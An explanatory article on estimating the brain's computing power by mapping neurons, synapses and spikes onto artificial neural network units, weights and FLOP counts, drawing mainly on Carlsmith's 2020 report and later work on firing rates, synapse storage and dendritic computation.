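# Mapping the brain onto artificial neural networks to estimate brain-equivalent compute

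## What would it mean to match a brain to an artificial network?

Brain-equivalent compute is the computing power a machine would need to match a human brain. Researchers and forecasters have estimated it for decades, mostly to judge when computers might become powerful enough to run an artificial intelligence of human ability. Many of these estimates compare the brain to an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind present language models and image recognisers. The brain contains neurons, cells that pass electrical and chemical signals to one another, while an artificial neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another. If a neuron corresponds to a unit, and a junction between neurons to a connection between units, then anyone who knows how much arithmetic the artificial network needs for each unit and connection can count the parts of the brain and calculate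 a total.

Neuroscience and AI share a vocabulary because the builders of the first artificial networks took their terms from neuroscience. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, traces the artificial unit to a time when researchers thought neurons signal mainly by how often they fire, and simplified the cell accordingly. Many later advances in AI owed nothing to biology. A shared name is therefore weak evidence that two things do the same amount of computing, and it helps to look at what each does.

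### One signal through a neuron

A neuron has a cell body, a set of branches that receive most of its inputs (the dendrites), and a long fibre that carries its output (the axon). The cell pumps ions across its membrane to maintain a voltage of about 60 to 70 millivolts between inside and outside. A signal begins when another neuron releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter next to one of the dendrites. The chemical binds to receptors, ion channels open, and the voltage in that part of the cell changes slightly. Some inputs excite the cell by moving the voltage towards a threshold, while others inhibit it by moving the voltage away.

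If the voltage reaches the threshold, another set of channels opens and the voltage jumps and falls back within milliseconds. This pulse is called a spike, or action potential. It runs down the axon to the endings, where it lets calcium in, and the calcium can trigger the release of neurotransmitter from small sacs. At this junction, called a synapse, the transmitter drifts across a narrow gap to the dendrite of the next neuron, where the sequence starts again.

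Most spikes are all-or-nothing, so a stronger input produces more spikes rather than bigger ones. The average number of spikes per second is the neuron's firing rate. Synapses differ in how strongly a spike affects the receiving cell, and neuroscientists often summarise this in one number, the synaptic weight, which is the expected size of one spike's effect through that synapse. The effect varies because neurotransmitter release is partly random, and a spike can arrive without triggering any. The weight also changes with the past activity of both cells, which neuroscientists call plasticity.

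*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, treats this textbook account as basically settled science. But after consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith came away with the clear impression that neuroscientists understand very little about how the brain as a whole processes information.

### One signal through an artificial unit

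An artificial unit receives a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ. It multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple non-linear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

For example, a unit might have inputs 1.0 and 0.5, weights 0.8 and −0.4, and a bias of −0.1. The sum is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5. One common choice of f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit's output, called its activation, is 0.5. This number is then an input to other units. The negative weight plays the role of an inhibitory synapse, and the bias works rather like a threshold. Training sets the weights and biases, which are the network's parameters.

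*An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) gives the same formula and presents a biological reading of it only as an illustration. This is normal in machine learning, which doesn't depend on the biology being right, but an estimate of brain compute requires it to be at least roughly right.

### The table of counterparts

| In the brain | In the artificial network | Where the pair is loose |
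|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Unit | Dendrites combine inputs in non-linear ways of their own; a unit adds them once |
| Synapse | Weight | A synapse transmits by chance and varies from moment to moment; a weight in a finished network stays fixed |
| Firing rate | Activation | The timing of spikes can carry information that a rate leaves out; an activation can be negative |
| Plasticity | Weight update | Synapses change while the brain is at work; most networks change only in a separate training stage |

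A compute estimate depends mostly on a further correspondence, which counts a spike arriving at a synapse as one use of a weight, or roughly one multiplication. Olin-Ammentorp calls this "undoubtedly reductive" but uses it in his own estimate, arguing that modern AI is built on the same simplification.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer study, reasons that a process inside a cell can matter to what the brain does only if it affects the signals that cell sends to others. A model that reproduces those signals may therefore omit or summarise the rest of the cell's chemistry. But reproducing them may take much more than a weighted sum. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, describe simple weighted-sum units as "dramatic oversimplifications of real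 neurons", mainly because of what dendrites do.

These two positions are compatible. A unit can resemble a neuron only slightly and still be useful for estimating compute, if we know how many units do the work of one neuron. When a pair in the table matches only loosely, the conversion rate between its members is uncertain, and it may be much more uncertain for some pairs than for others.

The mapping also leaves out parts of the artificial network. Language models rely on a step called attention, in which the network multiplies values it has just computed by one another rather than by stored weights. These multiplications add to the model's compute, but the table has no row for them.

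### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP per second. In the unit above, each input requires two FLOP, one to multiply and one to add. A network that uses every weight once per step therefore needs about two FLOP per weight per step.

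Runtime compute is the FLOP/s needed to run a finished system. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion FLOP per token. At ten tokens a second, its runtime compute is about 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s.

Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the system, not a rate per second. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, estimate it with a common rule of thumb, six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as the finished model would need to write 45 trillion tokens. Carlsmith gives an older example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture. Training it took about 10¹⁹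 FLOP, a billion times as much.

A brain estimate in FLOP/s describes the compute used while the brain is running. It doesn't establish how much compute it would take to produce a system with a brain's abilities. Forecasters have used runtime estimates to estimate training compute, since training a network means running it a very large number of times. But this step also requires assumptions about how much experience a system of a given size needs, which can't be derived from neuron counts.

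### Why FLOP/s can sit idle

A processor can only multiply numbers that have reached it. Most of a large model's weights sit in memory chips beside the processor, and the machine has to move them across before it can use them. Patel and Singh express the resulting limit with a standard formula, the roofline model:

achievable FLOP/s = the smaller of P and B × I

P is the processor's peak speed, B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the number of FLOP that the program performs for each byte it moves. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) lists P as 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and B as 3,350 gigabytes per second for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A program must therefore perform about 295 FLOP per byte (P divided by B) to reach the chip's peak speed.

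A language model writing for a single user falls far short of that. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used for two FLOP, so I is about 1. This limits the speed to 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, a third of one per cent of the peak. For the 8-billion-parameter model, fetching the weights takes nearly five milliseconds per token and the arithmetic less than two hundredths of a millisecond. Operators reduce this imbalance by batching, which means loading the weights once and using them for many users' requests together. Olin-Ammentorp points out that a brain processes a single stream of input as it arrives, without batching, and that its synapses stay where they are.

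Moving data also takes a lot of energy. Patel and Singh cite representative figures of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching a 64-bit number from off-chip memory, compared with a few picojoules for the arithmetic. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) therefore proposes four lines of research for machines that run language models, all concerning memory or the links between chips.

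Storage alone can also be the obstacle. Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain's long-term memory at 59 to 590 terabytes, based on the number of synapses and an estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse. That is roughly 200 to 2,000 times the 288 gigabytes held by the largest of the 170 AI accelerators he compares it with. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a simulation on the scale of a human brain, could not store the roughly 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a 2020 analysis in which memory bandwidth and the delay in links between processors were key bottlenecks for every type of neuron simulation that the researchers examined.

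Carlsmith deals with all this by assuming that memory and bandwidth are available in whatever amounts the FLOP/s require, within reason. He acknowledges that matching one of his FLOP/s figures therefore wouldn't show that a computer could do what a brain does.

### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Suppose a town wants to build a brick bridge and wonders whether it has enough bricks, but the only bridge anyone knows of is made of steel. An engineer could work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, and might arrive at 100,000. The town would then know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how few a better design would need. If somebody asked how many bricks are *equivalent* to the steel bridge, the engineer couldn't answer until they defined "equivalent".

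Carlsmith makes this comparison to explain why he gives no figure for "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain". He found that people use the phrase to mean at least four different things and shift between these meanings.

Under the standard of **task performance alone**, brain-equivalent compute is the smallest number of FLOP/s with which any program, however it works, could do the tasks that a brain does. A task here is a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and producing working code within an hour. The brain is only indirect evidence about this minimum, because its methods can be inefficient. For example, a person multiplying two 32-bit numbers in their head uses a great many spikes, while a computer needs one FLOP. Paul Christiano, one of Carlsmith's advisers, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most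 efficient possible, which would make the brain a better guide. Carlsmith did not investigate that claim.

**Performance in a brain-like way** requires the system to do the tasks by methods that resemble the brain's. Evidence from neuroscience bears directly on this standard, and the mapping fits it most naturally. But it is hard to say how close the resemblance has to be. Carlsmith asks what it would take to play the video game Donkey Kong "the way" an old microprocessor, the MOS 6502, plays it. A copy could reproduce every transistor, only the logic gates, or only the overall design, and each choice gives a different number of FLOP/s. A model of the brain could likewise reproduce ion channels, spikes or whole groups of neurons, and Carlsmith has not heard a principled way to choose.

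Matching a brain can mean matching its task performance with **a system that people could find**. This meaning counts the FLOP/s of systems that some real process of training or engineering could produce, since a program that exists only in theory is no use. Carlsmith prefers to count the compute of the first systems that humans will build to do the same tasks, because it bears most directly on forecasts. This is also the hardest figure to estimate from a brain. It requires knowing what kinds of training lead to what kinds of ability, which is a large part of what the forecaster wanted to find out.

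**Analogy with human-made computers.** Measuring a brain in operations per second, as people do with chips, requires deciding what counts as an operation. A chip's designers make that decision. In a brain, ion channels open and close far more often than spikes cross synapses, so anyone who counts one has to explain why they did not count the other. Carlsmith sees more promise in asking how many FLOP/s it would take to match anything useful that a perfectly skilled programmer could make the device do. For a graphics chip, the answer is roughly its rated speed, as it should be. Applying the question to a brain requires deciding whether programming it means teaching the person or adjusting the cells directly.

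Two people who quote the same figure can appear to agree while meaning different things by it. Counting spikes at synapses gives an estimate in the brain-like sense, but forecasting when AI will arrive requires one in the findable sense. Using the first for the second requires a separate argument that engineers will need about as much compute as evolution did, or some known multiple of it.

### Enough, and required

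Carlsmith's own target is more modest than any of the four. He looks for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for any task a human brain can do. One working design would show that a number is enough, but showing that it is required means ruling out every design that uses less compute, including those nobody has thought of yet. This is why he can think it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and still decline to call that the brain's requirement.

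How much detail is enough is still a matter of judgement. The case for a given compute figure depends on the claim that a model of the brain with a certain level of detail would reproduce what the brain does, and no one has tested such a claim on a whole human brain. Carlsmith noticed that some experts started with simple models that had already had some success and asked for evidence that more detail was necessary, while others started with the full biological complexity and asked for evidence that anything could safely be left out. When the evidence is thin, the starting point determines much of the answer, so two competent neuroscientists can agree on the measurements and still reach estimates several powers of ten apart.

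### Three tests of usefulness

A mapping this loose may still be good for something, and three tests help to tell.

A useful match would fix the order of magnitude of brain-equivalent compute, though nobody expects a precise figure. If reasonable ways of counting differ by a factor of 1,000, the gap is about ten doublings of computing power, or ten years if the power available doubles every year. A factor of a million is about twenty doublings, or twenty years at the same rate.

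One test of a brain-equivalent compute estimate is whether it predicts capability. If the estimate measures what matters for capability, systems far below it should fail at much of what people can do, and systems that reach it, with suitable training, should come close to matching people. Many exceptions in either direction would suggest that the estimate measures something else.

Another test of the mapping is whether it improves forecasts of AI. Forecasters can extend trends in what AI systems do and cost without comparing them to the brain. Even if the mapping gave a roughly correct figure for the brain's compute, it would fail this test if forecasters who ignored it did just as well.

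## How are synapses and spikes turned into a compute figure?

The most common way to estimate the brain's runtime compute is to count how many spikes arrive at synapses each second and then decide how much arithmetic each arrival is worth:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per spike through a synapse

A synapse receives spikes about as often as the neuron that sends them fires. For example, a neuron that fires once every two seconds and has 5,000 outgoing synapses produces 2,500 spike arrivals a second. If each arrival counts as one FLOP, the neuron adds 2,500 FLOP/s to the total. The formula does this calculation for all neurons at once by using an average firing rate.

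Carlsmith uses this count as the starting point of what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the compute needed to model the brain's signalling parts. He chooses a low and a high value for each factor:

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s runs from a hundredth of one chip to a hundred chips. That is a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. Synapse count and firing rate each contribute a factor of ten, and FLOP per spike contributes a factor of a hundred. Carlsmith separately estimates the compute needed for determining when a neuron fires and for learning, but he finds it plausible that the same range would cover those too.

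### Counting synapses

The number of neurons is the most certain figure here. Carlsmith relies on a 2009 count by Azevedo and colleagues, who found about 86 billion in the adult male brain, give or take 8 billion.

Synapses are harder to count than neurons. They measure 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers can see them only with an electron microscope, and they start to decay shortly after death. Most of the estimates that Carlsmith found give each neuron 1,000 to 10,000 synapses on average, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in the whole brain.

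### How often neurons fire

Some neurons in human cortical tissue can fire more than 300 times a second, but the average is far lower. In freely moving rats, individual cortical neurons fired 0.15 to 16 times a second, and group averages ranged from 1.5 to 4 times a second. BioNumbers' *Mean action potential firing rates of cortical neurons in freely moving rats* quotes these figures from a 2001 paper by David Attwell and Simon Laughlin.

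Recordings like these probably overstate the average, because experimenters searching with an electrode find the neurons that fire. *Neuron firing rates in humans*, a page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, suggests that around 90 per cent of neurons are "silent" enough for such experiments to miss them. It recommends scaling many estimates down about tenfold, which would lower the rat averages to 0.15–0.4 Hz. The correction is rough, since a 2005 paper by Shoham and colleagues, cited by Carlsmith, found that silent neurons are common only in some regions and cell types.

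Energy use provides a separate check. During a spike, sodium and potassium ions cross the cell's membrane, and the cell has to pump them back using ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) scaled Attwell and Laughlin's energy budget for the rat up to the larger neurons of the human cortex and estimated that this pumping uses 2.2 billion ATP molecules per spike.

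In AI Impacts' account of his calculation, the cortex has about 3.9 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a minute available for spiking, or 6.5 × 10¹⁸ a second. That is enough for about 3 billion spikes a second. Spread over the cortex's 19 billion neurons, this means the average neuron can fire only 0.16 times a second.

The estimated average firing rate depends on how much energy a spike uses. When Lennie chose values that all tend to understate that energy, he got 0.94 Hz. He also calculated that an average of 1.8 Hz would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 Hz would take more than the whole body uses.

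Under those limits, the firing rates in some recordings are too high to be typical. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* gives a baseline of about 25 Hz for pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex, in an area that processes sound. If all cortical neurons fired that fast, the cortex would use more energy than the body can supply. The paper warns that its data probably come mostly from large neurons with high firing rates. Nautilus' *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant* also concludes that the recorded cells are atypical, based on recordings in human patients, where cells often fire tens to hundreds of times a second. A small minority of neurons must be using most of the energy, while the rest may fire a few times a minute or less.

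Carlsmith gives the energy evidence the most weight and uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz. The experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10 Hz. An average of 10 Hz would raise his top figure to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but it would also mean that Lennie's estimate is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Lennie's limit applies to the cortex, but Carlsmith uses it for the whole brain. More than three quarters of the brain's neurons lie outside the cortex, and Shoham and colleagues list some of them, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, among the exceptions that are active. However, energy limits may also rule out some combinations of synapse count and firing rate within Carlsmith's range. Each additional synapse increases the energy a spike uses, so a brain with 10,000 synapses per neuron may not have enough energy for the higher firing rates. Carlsmith mentions this possibility but does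 not work it out.

### One addition per spike

Carlsmith's low value for the third factor is one FLOP. He credits the idea to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of the AI company Anthropic.

An artificial unit multiplies each input by a weight because the input can be any number. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the input is always 1 or 0 and no multiplication is needed. Each spike takes one FLOP, which adds the weight to the receiving cell's voltage. If the voltage is −65 millivolts and the weight is 0.3, the new voltage is −64.7. If an activation is instead treated as a firing rate, each connection needs two FLOP, but a neuron takes several spikes to express a rate, so this probably comes to fewer than two FLOP per spike.

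The chance that a spike releases neurotransmitter ranges from less than 10% at some synapses to more than 90% at others. A program can imitate this by drawing a random number, which Paul Christiano expected to take little compute. But Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, considered it an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in more complicated ways.

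A spike's effect also takes time, because ion channels in the receiving cell open and then gradually close, so its voltage rises and falls over some milliseconds. Two spikes that arrive close together add up differently from two that arrive far apart, and this can change when the cell fires. In 2010, Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs circuits modelled on biology, therefore allowed 40 FLOP per spike to calculate a response lasting 20 milliseconds. He meant this as a lower bound. Two of Carlsmith's experts instead thought a model could summarise these changes easily or leave them out.

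Carlsmith's high value of 100 FLOP covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves a margin for anything else Carlsmith may have missed. The factor that widens his range the most is therefore partly a safety margin, and more accurate measurements of synapses and firing rates would not narrow that factor.

### The same calculation since 1989

People have been making this estimate for more than 35 years. Carlsmith's survey includes versions by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (1996), the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1999) and the physicist Max Tegmark (2017). The supplement to *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) gives a recent estimate of 86 petaFLOP/s to 1.72 exaFLOP/s (8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s).

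| Estimate | Synapses | Firing rate | Total per second | Total if the rate were 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10¹⁵ | 10 Hz | 10¹⁶ synapse operations | 10¹⁵ |
| Freitas | 10¹³ | 10 Hz | 10¹⁴ bits | 10¹³ |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 Hz | about 10¹⁷ operations, at 5 bits per signal | about 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁴ | 200 Hz | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations | 10¹⁴ |
| Tegmark | 10¹⁵ | 1 Hz | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁵ |
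| Ma and Guo | 8.6 × 10¹³ to 8.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1,000 to 2,000 Hz | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 8.6 × 10¹³ to 8.6 × 10¹⁴ |

The last column replaces each author's firing rate with 1 Hz. All the totals except Freitas's then fall between roughly 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, which is just the usual range for the number of synapses. (Freitas assumed fewer neurons and fewer synapses for each. He also packed his bits into 64-bit words, which reduced his final figure to about 10¹² FLOP/s.)

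The agreement between these six estimates is therefore weak evidence. They all assume that a spike at a synapse is worth about one operation, or a few bits, and multiply that by similar anatomical figures, rather than measuring the brain's computing independently. As Carlsmith points out, if that approach is wrong, none of the results is a good guide.

A few estimates use other methods. Merkle also used the energy a spike needs to travel a given distance and the number of synapses along the way, and got about 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second. In 2012, Martins and colleagues analyzed the types of neuron in each brain region and estimated about 4.3 × 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses a second. Both results are less than five times Carlsmith's maximum of 10¹⁵, which gives some support to the number of events but doesn't show how much arithmetic each event requires. In 2005, Kurzweil allowed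 1,000 calculations per spike to cover interactions in the dendrites, which raised his upper estimate to 10¹⁹ calculations a second.

Ma and Guo's arithmetic for each synapse is almost the same as Carlsmith's, although their figures look much higher. They reason that a neuron summing the inputs from its synapses performs one fewer addition than it has synapses, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike. With 86 billion neurons firing at 0.1 to 1 Hz, this would come to 8.6 × 10¹² to 8.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, very close to Carlsmith's result for one FLOP per spike.

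Nearly all of the difference comes from the firing rate. After a spike, a neuron can't fire again for a short time, the refractory period, which Ma and Guo take to be between half a millisecond and one millisecond. They assume that every neuron fires again as soon as it can. Their result is a maximum, like a chip's rated speed, but a chip can come close to its rated speed with enough power and cooling. If Lennie is even roughly right, a living brain couldn't reach Ma and Guo's maximum, because firing at 1,000 Hz throughout would use dozens of times as much energy as the whole body does.

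Estimates based on other assumptions vary far more. In *Brain performance in FLOPS*, AI Impacts lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s, some of which it considers implausible on their face.

### Counting spikes or time steps

The count so far includes computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives. An ordinary artificial network, by contrast, is usually dense, meaning that every connection takes part in every step, whatever the input.

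If a synapse's presynaptic neuron fires once in ten seconds, a program that responds only to spikes performs one addition for that synapse in that time. A dense network that updates every 10 milliseconds uses 2,000 FLOP, because it performs a multiplication and an addition in each of 1,000 steps, including the 999 in which it multiplies the weight by zero.

The same comparison for the whole brain is:

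spikes only: 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

dense network: 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 100 steps per second × 2 FLOP = 2 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

These ranges don't overlap, although they describe the same synapses. The estimate also depends on the length of the step. Many brain simulations use steps of one millisecond, which would raise the dense figure to between 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A language model with one parameter per synapse, writing ten tokens a second, would need only 2 × 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The anatomy doesn't determine which of these steps corresponds to a moment of brain activity.

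Carlsmith prefers to count spikes. He regards the wasted multiplications as an engineering problem and sees no reason to think the brain's abilities depend on them. A large brain simulation that Ananthanarayanan and colleagues ran in 2009 avoided these multiplications by calculating synapses only when spikes reached them, though it still updated every neuron at each time step. The lower count is reasonable if the question is how many FLOP/s would be enough in principle.

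A forecaster estimating compute for the first systems people will build has more reason to use the dense count, because it is closer to how most present networks run. Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, reports that often between half and nearly all of the numbers in deep-learning calculations are zero, and Carlsmith mentions new hardware designed to skip them. But the dense count could also be too high. An activation can take many values at each step, while a spike is either present or absent. A network that does hundreds of times more arithmetic per connection might achieve more with each one, and so need fewer connections than the brain has synapses.

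Both counts leave out the cost of holding information that a program isn't using at the moment. Van Son (2018), in *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations*, proposes a measure that includes it:

C = I(1) + I(2) + … + I(Λ)

Here C is the compute used, Λ is the number of steps, and I is the number of bits that the machine stores at each step, including those needed to describe the machine itself. A synapse counts at every step because it stores information, even if its neuron never fires. This allows comparisons between brains and chips that have very different balances of memory and arithmetic. The result still depends on the chosen step length, since doubling the number of steps doubles C.

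### How much a synapse stores

So far, a FLOP has meant one operation on numbers of any precision. Computers commonly use 16 or 32 bits per number, much more than a synapse seems to need.

The most widely cited measurement is by Bartol and colleagues, who concluded in 2015 that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable strengths (2^4.7 ≈ 26). They defined "distinguishable" using a standard from perception experiments, under which an ideal observer judges correctly 69 per cent of the time whether a signal is above or below a threshold. A stricter standard would give fewer strengths and fewer bits.

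Carlsmith found other estimates both above and below this one. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom cited evidence in 2008 for figures from 0.25 to 5 bits. Lahiri and Ganguli wrote in 2013 that some synapses may have as few as two strengths, or one bit. They also cited an experiment in which synapses changed by small degrees. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggested "a few" bits and said noise may prevent the brain from setting the strength very precisely. A 1999 textbook by Christof Koch gives 6 to 7 bits for the voltage of a whole cell.

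Carlsmith guesses from this that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. His FLOP are therefore less precise than the 32-bit or 64-bit operations that computer makers often use to quote speeds, so comparing them one for one makes the brain seem to need somewhat more compute than he intends.

Ma and Guo estimate precision very differently, at 34 to 138 bits per operation, and put the brain's storage capacity at up to 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes. The higher figures assume that a neuron can distinguish moments 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds apart, which is the Planck time and, in their view, the physical limit. They say the biological limit is unknown but might lie between an attosecond and a picosecond. Even a picosecond is a billionth of a millisecond, and the most precise spike timing Carlsmith mentions, in some sensory systems, is about a millisecond or a little finer. Ma and Guo's highest compute figure, 6.24 × 10¹⁸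 FLOP/s, comes from this storage estimate, so it has the same weakness.

These measurements help assess whether forecasters can treat one synapse as one parameter. At 4.7 bits each, the brain's synapses would hold the 59 to 590 terabytes mentioned earlier, while the same number of 16-bit parameters would take up 200 to 2,000 terabytes. Counting only the information in its strength, a synapse stores about 0.3 times as much as a 16-bit parameter, or one sixteenth as much if it has only two possible strengths.

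But a synapse also joins two particular neurons. With 86 billion neurons there are about 7 × 10²¹ ordered pairs, and at most one pair in seven million can have a synapse, so the choice of partner is information too. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, nearly eight times the 4.7 bits Bartol and colleagues found for the strength. The real figure is probably lower, because neurons connect mainly to others nearby. A dense artificial network doesn't need to store its wiring separately, because each weight's place in memory already determines which units it connects. If we add the full 36 bits for the partner to the 4.7 for the strength, a synapse comes to about 2.5 parameters instead of 0.3.

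Counting each synapse as one parameter may give a total that is several times too high or too low, even if the brain and the network use their storage equally well. Such an error would have little effect on the compute count, because each spike still uses the synapse once. It would matter more for an argument that a model with 10¹⁴ parameters has reached the size of a brain.

### How confident Carlsmith is

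Carlsmith considers the synapse count alongside several other methods. He judges it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. Both probabilities express his personal confidence.

The lower figure, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is in the middle of Carlsmith's range on a logarithmic scale, and quite different assumptions lead to it. A brain with 10¹⁵ synapses, a firing rate of 1 Hz and one addition per spike needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and so does one with 10¹⁴ synapses, a rate of 0.1 Hz and 100 FLOP per spike. Reaching 10²¹ FLOP/s would take a million FLOP per spike, even with the highest synapse count and firing rate in his range. Carlsmith doubts that the brain needs so much, partly because of physical limits on how much computing its energy supply could support.

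He is a philosopher by training and stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter. He also warns that the experts who agreed to speak to him were not a representative sample and may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than their colleagues.

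## How much more does a neuron compute than an artificial unit?

Counting the spikes that arrive at synapses leaves out the computation that determines whether the receiving neuron fires. The brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons, but spikes reach an average synapse seconds apart, while programs that model neurons often update each neuron every millisecond. These frequent updates make up for the smaller number of neurons, so the brain's total also depends on how much arithmetic each update takes.

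### What dendrites do to a signal

The simplest neuron models, called point neurons, treat dendrites as wires that carry every input to the cell body, where the inputs add up. Real dendrites are thin and leaky, so signals weaken as they travel, and distant branches affect each other only a little. Each branch can therefore process its inputs partly independently of the rest of the cell.

Much of this processing depends on NMDA receptors, one of the two types that excitatory synapses in the cortex mostly use. The other type, AMPA receptors, let current in whenever neurotransmitter binds to them. NMDA receptors let in little current unless the voltage in their part of the dendrite has already risen, because at rest a magnesium ion blocks their channel. A synapse with NMDA receptors therefore has a larger effect if its neighbours have just been active. The current through NMDA receptors lasts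 tens of milliseconds, which gives inputs time to combine.

If enough neighbouring synapses are active together, their current raises the voltage, the higher voltage opens more NMDA channels, and the branch produces a local spike, which doesn't always make the whole cell fire. Ten inputs close together on one branch can therefore have a much larger effect than ten inputs on ten branches. A weighted sum can't reproduce this, since it gives the same result wherever the ten inputs are on the cell.

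Dendritic spikes seem to be common in living animals. Carlsmith cites measurements by Moore and colleagues (2017), who found five times as many spikes in dendrites as in cell bodies during deep sleep and ten times as many while the animals explored. Spikes use a lot of energy, so their frequency in dendrites is some evidence that they do something useful there.

Human dendrites can also produce a kind of spike that nobody had described before 2020. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on brain tissue that surgeons removed while treating epilepsy or tumours. It describes calcium spikes that Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded in human pyramidal cells. These spikes are largest when the input only just reaches the threshold and get smaller when it is stronger. In a detailed computer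 model of such a cell, a dendrite could therefore respond to either of two inputs but not to both at once, an operation called "exclusive or" (XOR).

A single artificial unit that is active when its weighted sum plus a bias b is above zero can't compute XOR, which requires it to be active when exactly one of two inputs is on. To respond to each input alone, the unit needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, and to stay inactive without any input it needs b ≤ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since −b is at least zero, the unit is also active when both inputs are on, which violates XOR.

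Three units are enough, though. If f is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero, one unit can compute f(x − y), another f(y − x), and a third can add the results. Gidon's finding therefore shows that a human neuron may do something no single unit can, but imitating it takes very little arithmetic.

### Why branches may add little arithmetic

In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues tested how well small networks could reproduce the output of a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron. Their one-layer network summed all the inputs and explained 82 per cent of the variance in the simulated neuron's output. In their two-layer network, each branch summed its own inputs and applied a non-linear function before the cell body combined the results. This network explained 94 per cent, so treating the branches separately removed two thirds of the unexplained variance.

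The improvement may depend on the inputs. Poirazi and colleagues used extremely varied patterns, spread unevenly over the cell. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) used patterns more like those in a living brain, on a simulation of a different cortical neuron. They predicted its voltage with over 90 per cent accuracy by applying one non-linear function to the sum of all inputs.

Dario Amodei suggested to Carlsmith that the tree shape of dendrites limits how much they can add to a compute estimate. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and allow 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each non-linear function. A point neuron then costs:

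1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP

With ten branches of 100 inputs each, the cost is:

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The branches add only 11 per cent. More branches would cost more, but in a tree every junction merges at least two signals into one, so 1,000 inputs can pass through at most 999 junctions. Carlsmith accordingly takes the number of inputs as the limit on the number of non-linear functions. In the extreme case, each input has its own function and there is nothing to add up inside a branch:

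1,000 × 10 + 1,000 + 10 = 11,010 FLOP

This is about 11 times the compute of the point neuron. The limit relies on the assumptions that each function takes little compute and that signals run only towards the cell body. Spikes that travel back from the cell body into the dendrites complicate the second assumption, although the dendritic tree still restricts how much its branches can affect each other. Several of Carlsmith's experts were sympathetic to the argument, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was sceptical.

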